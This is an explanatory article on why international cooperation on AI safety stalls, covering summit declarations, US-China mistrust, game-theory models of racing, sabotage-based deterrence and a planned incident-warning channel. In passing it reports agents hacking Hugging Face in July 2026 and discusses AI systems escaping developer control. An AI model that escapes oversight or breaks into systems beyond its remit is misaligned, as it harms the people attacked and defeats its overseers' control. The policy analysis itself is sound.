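# Obstacles to international cooperation on AI safety: mistrust, unequal capabilities and different governance models

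## What states do together on AI safety, and what gets in the way

International cooperation on AI safety is work that governments do together to reduce dangers from artificial intelligence. It ranges from joint reports on what the technology can do to limits on how far anyone may develop it, although no AI summit has yet produced such a limit. Governments have a reason to cooperate because these dangers can cross borders. Someone in one country can use a model from another to break into a hospital's computers, and a system that escapes its developer's control may not stay in the country where it was built.

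In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published after hosting the first summit on AI safety, 28 countries and the European Union focused on "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They warned that these models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either because people misuse them or because the models do not follow human intent. They worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The United States and China, which build most of these models, both endorsed the declaration. Countries have done little joint work on AI safety since then, with the least between the United States and China.

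### Kinds of joint safety work

The kinds of joint work differ in how much a state gives up by taking part.

Shared scientific assessment requires the least commitment from governments. They ask experts to survey the evidence on what AI can do and what risks it poses, and none of them has to act on the result. The best-known example is the International AI Safety Report. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU noted its interim edition at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and resolved to support more such reports.

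In shared testing, governments use common methods to test models for dangerous abilities, or exchange the tests. This is more delicate because a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains knowledge that a government would rather keep secret, and the results reveal how strong a country's models are. A smaller meeting at Bletchley dealt with testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as participants, but not China.

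Incident warning means telling other governments when an AI system has failed dangerously or been used in an attack. It takes little money, but the government giving the warning has to admit a failure, possibly to a rival that could exploit it. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such warnings (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

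States that adopt common standards give up some freedom to write their own laws for developers. One such standard would be a shared threshold, a level of ability above which a model counts as a severe risk unless its developer adds safeguards. The ministers in Seoul hoped to have proposals for such thresholds ready before the next summit, in Paris, but the statement that governments signed there nine months later contains no thresholds.

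Limits on development are the most demanding form of cooperation. A state would agree not to train models beyond a certain size or ability, or to do so only after meeting certain safety conditions. It would give up any economic or military advantage those models might bring, and it would have to let others verify its compliance. Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, considers enforceable agreements politically untenable at present for both leading powers, China and the United States. It argues that China cannot let outsiders inspect its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it), while the United States has no incentive to bind its industry by treaty when it can choose to regulate at home.

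This ranking is rough because the difficulty also depends on which states are cooperating. Allies may find it easier to agree on a testing standard than rivals do to report an accident.

### The summit record

Governments have set out most of their shared intentions at four summits. The table uses official copies of the texts: the Bletchley text from the UK government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* from the Australian government (2024), the Paris statement from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* from the Embassy of India in Belgrade (2026).

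| Summit | Date | Main text | US endorsed | China endorsed | Official copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes | UK government |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (leaders) and Seoul Ministerial Statement | Yes, both | No, neither | Australian government |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | No | Yes | Prime Minister of Canada |
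| New Delhi | 18–19 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit Declaration | Yes | Yes | Embassy of India in Belgrade |

The two powers endorsed a common declaration twice, at Bletchley and in New Delhi, but the two texts differ considerably. At Bletchley they accepted that AI might cause a catastrophe and set an agenda of building a shared understanding of the risks and developing national policies to address them, which "may differ based on national circumstances". In New Delhi they took note of voluntary projects on skills, energy use, scientific research and access to AI. The New Delhi declaration never uses the word "safety", and its short passage on risk concerns "security" and "industry-led voluntary measures". Support grew from 28 countries at Bletchley to more than 80 for the New Delhi declaration. By 24 February 2026 the total was 91 countries and organisations, according to IANS's *91 countries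 and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

The Seoul summit produced the most concrete list of joint work. In an annex to the leaders' declaration, the signatories spoke of creating evaluations together, sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring incidents, promoting international standards and building a network of research bodies. The signatories were the same ten countries, plus the EU, that had met on testing at Bletchley, so the group had formed before Seoul and without China. The lists of names do not show whether China refused to join or was never invited. The leaders also pledged "to protect and promote democratic values", a phrase that is not in the Bletchley text and would have been awkward for China to sign. But the ministers' broader statement omits that phrase, and China is not among its signatories either.

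The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris summit declaration, for what CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes as very different reasons. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance. PBS's *Vance rails against excessive regulation at Paris AI summit* reports that US Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation in his speech there. A year later the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes as noteworthy after the refusal in Paris. The New Delhi declaration is not binding, however, and a signature on a summit text is weak evidence that a government will do safety work with the other signatories.

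### Mistrust, unequal capabilities and governance models

Mistrust here means expecting another state to cheat on an agreement or to hide the purpose of its proposals. The United States and China mistrust each other. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that the United States accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" attempts to copy the capabilities of American models. China responds that the United States wants to hold back Chinese companies and build a "monopoly of the AI industry". Both accusations are about motive, and the two countries are making them before they have any agreement on AI development that either could break.

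The second obstacle is the capability gap, meaning the difference between states in the strength of their AI models, or in the talent, money and compute behind them. Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run models. US-led export controls, for instance, keep the world's most advanced AI chips out of China. Even so, China has spent the year closing the gap, according to Hajdari (2026) in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*.

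The gap between these two countries and everyone else is larger. Chatham House puts China's expected AI investment for 2025 at $98 billion and reported private investment in the United States at $110 billion. The American figure excludes public money, so the two are not directly comparable, but together the two countries outspend the rest of the world. Most developing countries have no frontier models and depend on technology from one of the two leaders, so many of them put access to AI ahead of rules for it.

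A state's AI governance model covers who makes the rules, what the rules protect and how officials enforce them. In February 2025 PBS contrasted the hands-off approach of the United States with Europe's strict regulation and China's expansion of AI through state-backed technology companies. States with such different systems may disagree about whether a common rule is legitimate. At the New Delhi summit, the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He argued that governance has to fit the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local". He objected to rules written above the national level, but in the same speech he called for a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property.

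In practice the three obstacles are hard to separate, and all of them were present in a dispute in September 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development on safety grounds. He also wanted the US government to slow China's progress, partly by keeping chip restrictions in place. He wrote that a global slowdown would need the cooperation of China, "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities". ABC News reported that China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering", and that the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

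That reading of the essay is understandable. If both countries slowed down while only one could buy the best chips, the leading country would keep its lead. The proposal would have that effect even if Amodei is entirely sincere about the danger. A state that is behind cannot easily tell a safety measure from an attempt to keep it behind, so the gap creates mistrust. Mistrust in turn widens the gap. American companies defend their country's lead as a matter of national security, and the controls that protect the lead give Beijing more reason to be suspicious.

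The rivalry between the United States and China and their governance models also affect each other. President Trump has argued against stricter AI regulation on the ground that it could let China overtake the United States. In turn, the two governance models make each country's promises harder for the other to trust. In the United States, private companies make most of the important decisions about frontier models, and Chatham House argues that governments generally lack the computing power, expertise and legal authority to examine those models independently or to force disclosure. Beijing would therefore have to trust a promise that Washington might be unable to keep, even if it were sincere. Washington has nearly the opposite worry about China, that where the state directs the laboratories, a company's assurance is only as reliable as the government's.

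### Racing or holding back

How much this matters depends on what a state would want to do if it knew its rival was holding back. There are two simple models of this in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. In both, states A and B decide at the same time whether to hold back on AI development or race. The numbers rank each state's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first.

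In the prisoner's dilemma, the best outcome for each state is to race alone.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better in either case, and B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. Trust doesn't help, at least in a single round, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back still does better by racing. Changing the result requires changing the payoffs, for example with a penalty for racing that is large and hard to escape.

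In the assurance game each state likes joint restraint best.

| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A government might have these preferences if it thought that racing was dangerous even for the winner, for example because it could lose control of its own system. A then wants to do the same as B, whether B holds back or races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one the two states reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

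A may need to be confident that B will hold back. If the numbers measure how good each outcome is, rather than just ranking them, A should hold back only if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is above one half. If holding back alone would be a disaster, worth −5 instead of 1, that chance has to be above seven eighths. Two governments that both want restraint can therefore end up racing because of a fairly modest doubt about what the other will do.

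Observers disagree about which game the United States and China are playing. Chatham House describes a contest for an AI so powerful that it would give the winner an advantage no rival could match, which is close to the prisoner's dilemma. The American technology leaders who say that preventing a rogue AI depends partly on cooperation with China describe something closer to the assurance game.

### What to do about it

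Views on how to deal with these obstacles fall into five broad groups. Sceptics think rivalry rules out agreements on AI development, perhaps until a crisis makes inaction worse than coordination, which is roughly what Chatham House expects. A second group wants rivals to begin with cooperation that needs little trust. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told ABC News that Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, "just need to create political space" by acknowledging that AI endangers both countries. A third group thinks small steps will not match the danger and wants the leading powers to accept binding limits that each can verify. A fourth, focused on countries without frontier AI, argues that every state needs a say, whether in the new United Nations bodies on AI or in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose founding agreement 29 states signed in July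 2026. The fifth thinks willing countries should go ahead without the rest, as a network of AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models, has begun to do.

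## The view that rivalry rules out agreements on AI development

Most sceptics about AI agreements accept that the dangers cross borders. They doubt that the governments that matter will want an agreement badly enough, and early enough, to make the sacrifices it would require. The AI policy scholar Anton Leicht argues this in detail in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, writing that "insurmountable timing problems render meaningful a priori international governance nearly impossible". He uses "a priori" to describe institutions, treaties and commitments that states create before anyone develops and deploys very powerful AI. He also blames national interests and political incentives.

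### Why no major power would offer acceptable terms

Leicht starts with the naval arms race that continued after the First World War. Reasonable arguments for ending it had no effect for years, and the Washington Naval Treaty came only in 1922, when Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had little need for more ships. He thinks an AI agreement would need a similar change in incentives, and he argues that none of the possible parties has the incentive now.

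The United States matters most because American companies build most frontier models and the country controls much of the compute supply chain. The US government can regulate those companies without a treaty, and it has no regulatory standard of its own to spread abroad. It may want things like manufacturing or military bases from foreign governments, but it doesn't want them to do more about AI, least of all regulate it.

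Leicht says he is no expert on China and leaves its domestic politics aside. He argues that a Chinese-led agreement would fail without equally strong American backing, because any country that joined would risk losing access to American chips and models. He thinks middle powers cannot take the lead either, because they know less about AI than the governments they would want to constrain, and the leading powers may see their proposals as attempts to catch up.

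Verification makes an agreement harder for both leading powers to accept. Inspectors might need access to model weights and training processes, or have to track chips, including those smuggled into China. Even a lighter system could force a developer to reveal how much compute it used, which a state may want to hide. Leicht accepts that researchers have made verification more feasible, but he doubts that deeply suspicious governments would trust it.

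The last step is that governments disagree about how much AI matters and change their minds as it advances. The EU's AI Act began as technical legislation for a consumer market. Once AI became politically important, senior politicians reopened compromises their officials had already reached, and the act almost failed. A treaty negotiated over several years could face several such reversals.

Leicht therefore wants experts to prepare for "a posteriori" governance, meaning agreements that respond to powerful AI after its deployment. He names four possible triggers:

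- attacks using AI that threaten states
- the spread of superintelligence to rogue actors
- an arms race that becomes costly for the countries leading it
- economic disruption that causes mass migration

He expects heads of government to negotiate narrow deals in a hurry. Experts should prepare short proposals in advance, divided into parts that leaders can adopt separately, and should brief countries that might mediate, such as Switzerland and Qatar.

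Leicht's account of American indifference is more convincing for harms from American models than for harms from Chinese ones, which Congress cannot regulate. A larger problem is that governments can react afterwards only if the disaster leaves them able to. Reacting afterwards may work for a cyberattack, but it would not work for a system that permanently escapes human control, and his list covers superintelligence only once it spreads, not when it first appears.

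Chatham House reaches much the same conclusion, though not fully independently, since it draws on Leicht's work. It adds a further obstacle besides Chinese secrecy and American self-sufficiency, the fear of losing the race to superintelligence, which politicians use to answer calls for a slowdown.

People who hold this view also doubt that anyone could run an agreement. The United Nations generally cannot overrule states on technology, and its search for consensus tends to weaken the agreements they sign. Regulators are short of money. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act, while industry estimates put the 2026 capital spending of the largest data-centre companies at $527 billion. Those companies also hold most of the evidence about what their models can do, so governments could end up arguing over whether anyone had broken the rules, a problem that more political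 will in Washington or Beijing would not solve by itself.

### Washington's case for keeping its lead

In arguing that stricter regulation could let China overtake the United States, President Trump treats falling behind as the main danger. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, he gave another reason for opposing regulation, saying that AI is "almost completely good", though its "bad elements" need careful management. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" and would not allow anything that stifled the technology.

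Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), a Turkish report of the same speech, gives one word of that sentence as "globalist" instead of "robust". If Trump said "robust", he was rejecting strict rules everywhere, including at home, but if he said "globalist", he was repeating what Michael Kratsios had told the New Delhi summit. The administration's record fits both readings, since Chatham House notes that Trump has also tried to stop individual American states from regulating AI.

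Anadolu Agency also reports that Trump was proud of America's place as "world leader" in AI. To a government that thinks this way, a shared limit looks unattractive because it delays benefits and gives a rival time to catch up. But a lead does not protect a country from losing control of its own system. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race is itself a serious security risk for the United States. They would rather make the country's AI industry more resilient.

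Trump has rejected common rules but still talks about cooperation. China's foreign ministry said he called for cooperation on "super intelligence" while in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), but the ministry described no specific safety mechanism.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

If neither power will agree to a limit, each could still threaten to stop the other by force. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang set out this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, which they define as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Such a system might give its owner weapons that no other state could resist, or it might escape control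 and threaten everyone. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and fear of sabotage would discourage states from trying. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In prisoner's dilemma terms, the threat reduces the benefit of racing while the other side holds back.

A state would carry out the threatened attacks in stages, beginning with covert operations that spoil a training run, then moving to open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres. The most severe stage is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest attacks gives the other side a chance to back down.

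The trigger is a bid for dominance. The clearest example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy and design their successors. A small lead could then quickly become overwhelming.

For the threat to work, each state must be able to track its rival's chips, data centres and compute, as well as what the leading scientists are doing. It must also be able to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer chatbots. The projects have to stay vulnerable, so under the scheme states should not harden them heavily against attack. States should also build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

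### Objections to deterrence, and the replies

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast the proposal with nuclear deterrence, where a missile launch is an unmistakable reason to retaliate. AI has no equivalent, because a country could approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that drawing the line at fully automated research would be too late, because a state would have very little time to respond after a rival crossed it.

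Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that under most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also think a vague threat can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying the threshold, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. The comparison is imperfect because everyone notices a national blackout, but outsiders may not notice a laboratory automating a little more of its research each month.

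AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) examines that difficulty. Counting chips can miss an advance in algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress may also be too fast or too widely spread for spies to follow, and the spying itself could provoke a confrontation. A false alarm might then start a conflict, and a missed advance might give one side permanent dominance. Each government also has a reason to attack first if it expects the other to attack on poor information.

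MIRI argues that the proposed remedy is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can start with the espionage states already do and develop into formal verification. They add that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their scheme. That is fair, but it doesn't show that deterrence would be stable early on, when it relies on espionage alone.

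Sabotage may also fail to stop an AI project. Developers can return to an earlier saved version of a model after an attack on its training. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could reach. If sabotage only delays a project, a government that expects either to dominate the world or to be subjugated will probably carry on. The threat would then have to include punishment beyond the AI project, which is much more dangerous.

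Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are more exposed than this suggests. The largest data centres are hard to put underground because they produce so much heat, most laboratories have lax security, and states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A state that hardened its projects would also spend money it could have used on research, and would reveal its intentions. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left.

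A state might not dare to carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for nuclear retaliation against a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats his earlier warning, made with two RAND colleagues, of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would justify an attack. He proposes that the two powers promise not to attack each other's AI projects and that they make their societies more resilient, but he concedes that they trust each other too little for promises alone to work.

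Hendrycks and Khoja regard a state that bids for total dominance as the aggressor and a state that threatens sabotage in response as defending itself. They expect governments to accept this view, just as governments came to accept a nuclear doctrine that would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also present deterrence as a path to agreement, because its more stable forms include verification and enforcement. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the sceptical case, because if Leicht is right that neither power will accept the burdens of inspection, only the less stable forms of deterrence remain.

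### What the sceptical view predicts

The claim that there will be no agreement before a crisis is hard to refute if almost any agreement can count as a response to one. Leicht classes the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as reactive, even though it aimed to prevent an Iranian bomb, because the world already knew what nuclear weapons could do. A fairer test is whether states limit a dangerous kind of AI before it has done serious harm. The planned US-China channel for incident warnings does not meet that test because it does not limit either country's AI development.

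| Claim | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements follow harm (Leicht) | The two powers accept no binding limits before a crisis, and only narrow ones after it | Both accept verified limits as a precaution |
| Institutions are too weak (Chatham House) | UN bodies produce texts without force, and smaller countries put access ahead of rules | A UN process produces a rule that a leading power obeys at real cost |
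| A lead is worth more than common rules (US administration) | Washington talks to Beijing but refuses shared limits | Washington accepts a shared limit while it is still ahead |
| Rivals will sabotage a bid for dominance (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Governments say which AI projects they will not tolerate, and act against them | A state visibly automates its AI research and its rival does nothing |

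The first and last claims depend on different assumptions about governments. Leicht describes foreign ministries that barely grasp what AI could do, while deterrence works only if leaders are so sure of AI's power that they would risk a war over it. Evidence that governments are complacent about AI would therefore support Leicht and weaken the case for deterrence. Mazarr sees little sign so far that either Washington or Beijing expects a sudden, decisive shift in power.

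Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* assigns probabilities to the deterrence claim, with China as the state threatening sabotage. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. In that case, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and, if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The product of all three, about 25%, is the chance of a delay followed by American restraint, though Delaney presents it as the chance of the delay alone. His first two figures imply about 42% for the delay. Successful attacks on data centres would confirm only part of the theory, because deterrence also requires the threatened state to stop racing.

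## The view that rivals should begin with cooperation that needs little trust

People who want rivals to start small accept much of the sceptical case. They neither expect nor ask Washington or Beijing to let the other's inspectors into a data centre. They argue that some safety work already serves both countries and would still be worth doing if relations got worse. Suppose an AI system in one country breaks into a power company in the other. Both governments would want to know quickly whether anyone had ordered the attack, because the victim might otherwise retaliate for an accident.

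Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures. Modest arrangements, such as a hotline or advance notice of a military exercise, help rivals avoid misreading each other. Some supporters hope they will lead to larger agreements. In an assurance game, a government that has given several honest warnings gives its rival reason to trust it enough to show restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, warnings could still prevent an accidental conflict, but they would not end the race.

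In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union, its Cold War enemy, basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) explain in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that this was possible because both sides clearly gained from preventing an accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets. AI safety research is often harder to separate from the rest of AI, so it matters more which topics rivals choose to work on together.

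### Safety research that gives little away

Bucknall and colleagues, a group led from the University of Oxford, describe four risks a state faces when it does technical safety research with a rival. The work might advance AI capabilities in general, because some safety methods also make models more useful. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer. The work might also help the rival more than the state itself, a particular worry for whichever state is ahead. It might expose secrets outside AI, such as details of the national infrastructure that researchers want to protect. Finally, it might let a hostile partner do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

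The study looks at these risks in four areas. Verification mechanisms are technical means of confirming a claim about an AI system, such as how much compute went into training it. Protocols are written procedures and good practices. Infrastructure covers shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluations test what models can do and how safe they are.

| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
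|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely, though some methods could uncover unknown properties of a model | Avoidable if both sides check only what they already know | A real concern for chips and data-centre security | A partner could build in a way to fake compliance |
| Protocols | Very unlikely on established topics | Minimal | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive topics | No direct harm, but states may bend standards in their own favour |
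| Infrastructure | Possible, perhaps to a small degree | Possible, but easier to notice on a shared system | Possible where it builds on national systems | A serious concern, through misuse of compute or tampering |
| Evaluations | Unlikely directly | A real concern where tests include ways to get the most out of a model | Depends on the subject: high for cyberattacks, low for bias | Low for shared test questions, higher for joint testing |

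Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals could share verification research and protocols more easily than infrastructure and evaluations, although they do not advise against sharing the latter two. Protocols carry little risk because they mostly set down what all the parties already know. The remaining danger is political abuse. Bucknall and colleagues cite China imposing on foreign companies standards that Chinese firms and officials had pushed through the International Telecommunication Union, but they regard such abuse as the exception.

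Cooperating on evaluations is harder because a good test has to find the most a model can do. Researchers discovered that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some of their systems. A government that shared a technique like that with a rival would improve the rival's models. A rival could also use a precise test of a dangerous ability to measure its own progress towards that ability.

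The favourable rating for verification is less obvious. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that designing checks for chips could require deep knowledge of the hardware, and that inspectors could learn how a data centre protects itself. They suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws, which would make a backdoor harder to hide. That is reasonable for research into methods, but it does not answer Anton Leicht's objection that governments would refuse to let anyone use those methods on their own laboratories. The study also leaves the benefits of each area for later work, so a protocol might be rated safe to share because it is too general to have any effect.

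It also considers a more practical protocol, a standard for reporting AI incidents. American and Chinese diplomats have since chosen the same subject.

### From the nuclear statement to the Washington summit

In November 2024, six months after the first official US-China talks on AI in Geneva, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement required very little trust because neither leader wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. It included no way to verify compliance. Bucknall and colleagues describe it as also keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, but the statement both governments published covers only the decision to use the weapons, so AI could still produce the warning on which a president acts.

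The Trump administration did not continue the talks at first. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes someone who had urged the incoming team to continue them and said they "didn't seem particularly interested". Anthropic's powerful new model Mythos then alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026. Before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May, officials quietly explored reviving talks on an emergency channel.

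The two governments gave different accounts of that visit. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Two days earlier, the White House had issued its own list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), which covers Boeing aircraft, beef, rare earths and new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI.

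US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that Bessent used the meeting to propose a system of notifications for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work. Twelve days earlier, three US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models.

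The United States made its proposal during a round of trade talks. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, had noted that both governments were coordinating on AI through their trade negotiators, who already met often. It expected the AI talks to lean towards trade issues such as export controls. However, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out controls on chip exports and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. Leaving chips out made an agreement easier to reach, but the agreement would not address China's main grievance.

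Beijing had accepted by the end of Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits", with a meeting in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House published almost the same wording. The Chinese list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

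The two governments' accounts visibly differ only in what they call the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The name itself hardly matters, but two governments that describe the same agreement differently within a day could also disagree about what counts as an incident. Berkowitz adds that the kinds of incident and notification were unclear.

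### The Shenzhen meeting

The channel was still a plan in November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Trump and Xi met nine days later at the APEC summit in Shenzhen.

The next day, Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He called the agreement very important, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention such an agreement. In that report, Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure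 that AI "always remains under human control". The longer Chinese-language report, Yang and Wang's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), does not mention military decisions either.

Xi's words are compatible with what Bessent described, so Bessent may well be right. But Bessent first spoke of humans being involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then of "major military actions". The first wording might cover a strike by a single drone, while the second might not. Without an agreed text, neither government could show that the other had broken its word.

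| Date | Understanding | Published by the US? | Published by China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes |
| May 2026 | Governments to hold a dialogue on AI | Not in the White House list of results | Yes |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Yes | Yes |
| November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Only in Bessent's interview | Not in Xinhua's reports of the meeting |

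In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". This is good news for those who want to start small, because the two countries can cooperate on one risk while they fight over chips. Sceptics can reply that the cooperation survives only because it avoids everything they are fighting over. Both points are fair. The events of autumn 2026 are evidence that rivals can take small steps together, but so far not that these steps lead to larger ones.

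Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. By early December, neither government appeared to have published rules for the incident channel, and Xinhua's reports from Shenzhen don't mention the channel or the round of talks planned for November.

### What a working incident channel needs

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told Lim and Kok that an alert system would not need strategic trust as long as both countries accepted that they are vulnerable. He said designated contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures would help the two sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis.

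The channel's contacts have to be specific people who are on duty at all hours, understand AI and can reach a minister. The trade negotiators who arranged the channel are not an obvious choice, because whoever receives a warning about a runaway program needs to know which networks to disconnect.

Classifying incidents matters because different kinds call for different information. If a system has escaped its developer's control, the other country needs to know how to recognise and stop it. If criminals have used a model to attack a hospital, investigators may need logs from the company that runs the model. If a military system has behaved oddly, the other country urgently needs to know that nobody ordered it. Bucknall and colleagues recommend that countries agree on a common definition of an AI incident, then specify what information governments should share, with whom, and how serious an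 incident must be before anyone has to report it.

The reporting threshold is difficult to set. If it is low, officials will receive so many reports that they stop reading them. A high threshold based on damage would exclude near misses, which can reveal a dangerous fault before it hurts anyone. One solution would be to base the threshold partly on what the system did. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that enters a foreign government's network without permission could then trigger a warning even if it caused no harm.

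Deadlines matter because an automated attack can spread in hours, and a government that waits until it fully understands an incident will warn too late. The rules could require a short first message within a day, with details to follow. It would cover what has happened, whether it is continuing and whether the sender's government ordered it. The sender could leave out how the model works, and so would reveal little.

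Companies also need a legal duty to report incidents, since they will often be the first to know. Lim and Kok describe private-sector involvement as a missing element of the American proposal. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In a case like that, the company holds the records that would explain what happened, but it may fear lawsuits, embarrassment and lost customers. The public databases of AI incidents depend on news articles, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, so an incident that a company keeps quiet may never appear in them. Without a reporting law, a government acting in good faith could still fail to warn its rival about the most important incidents.

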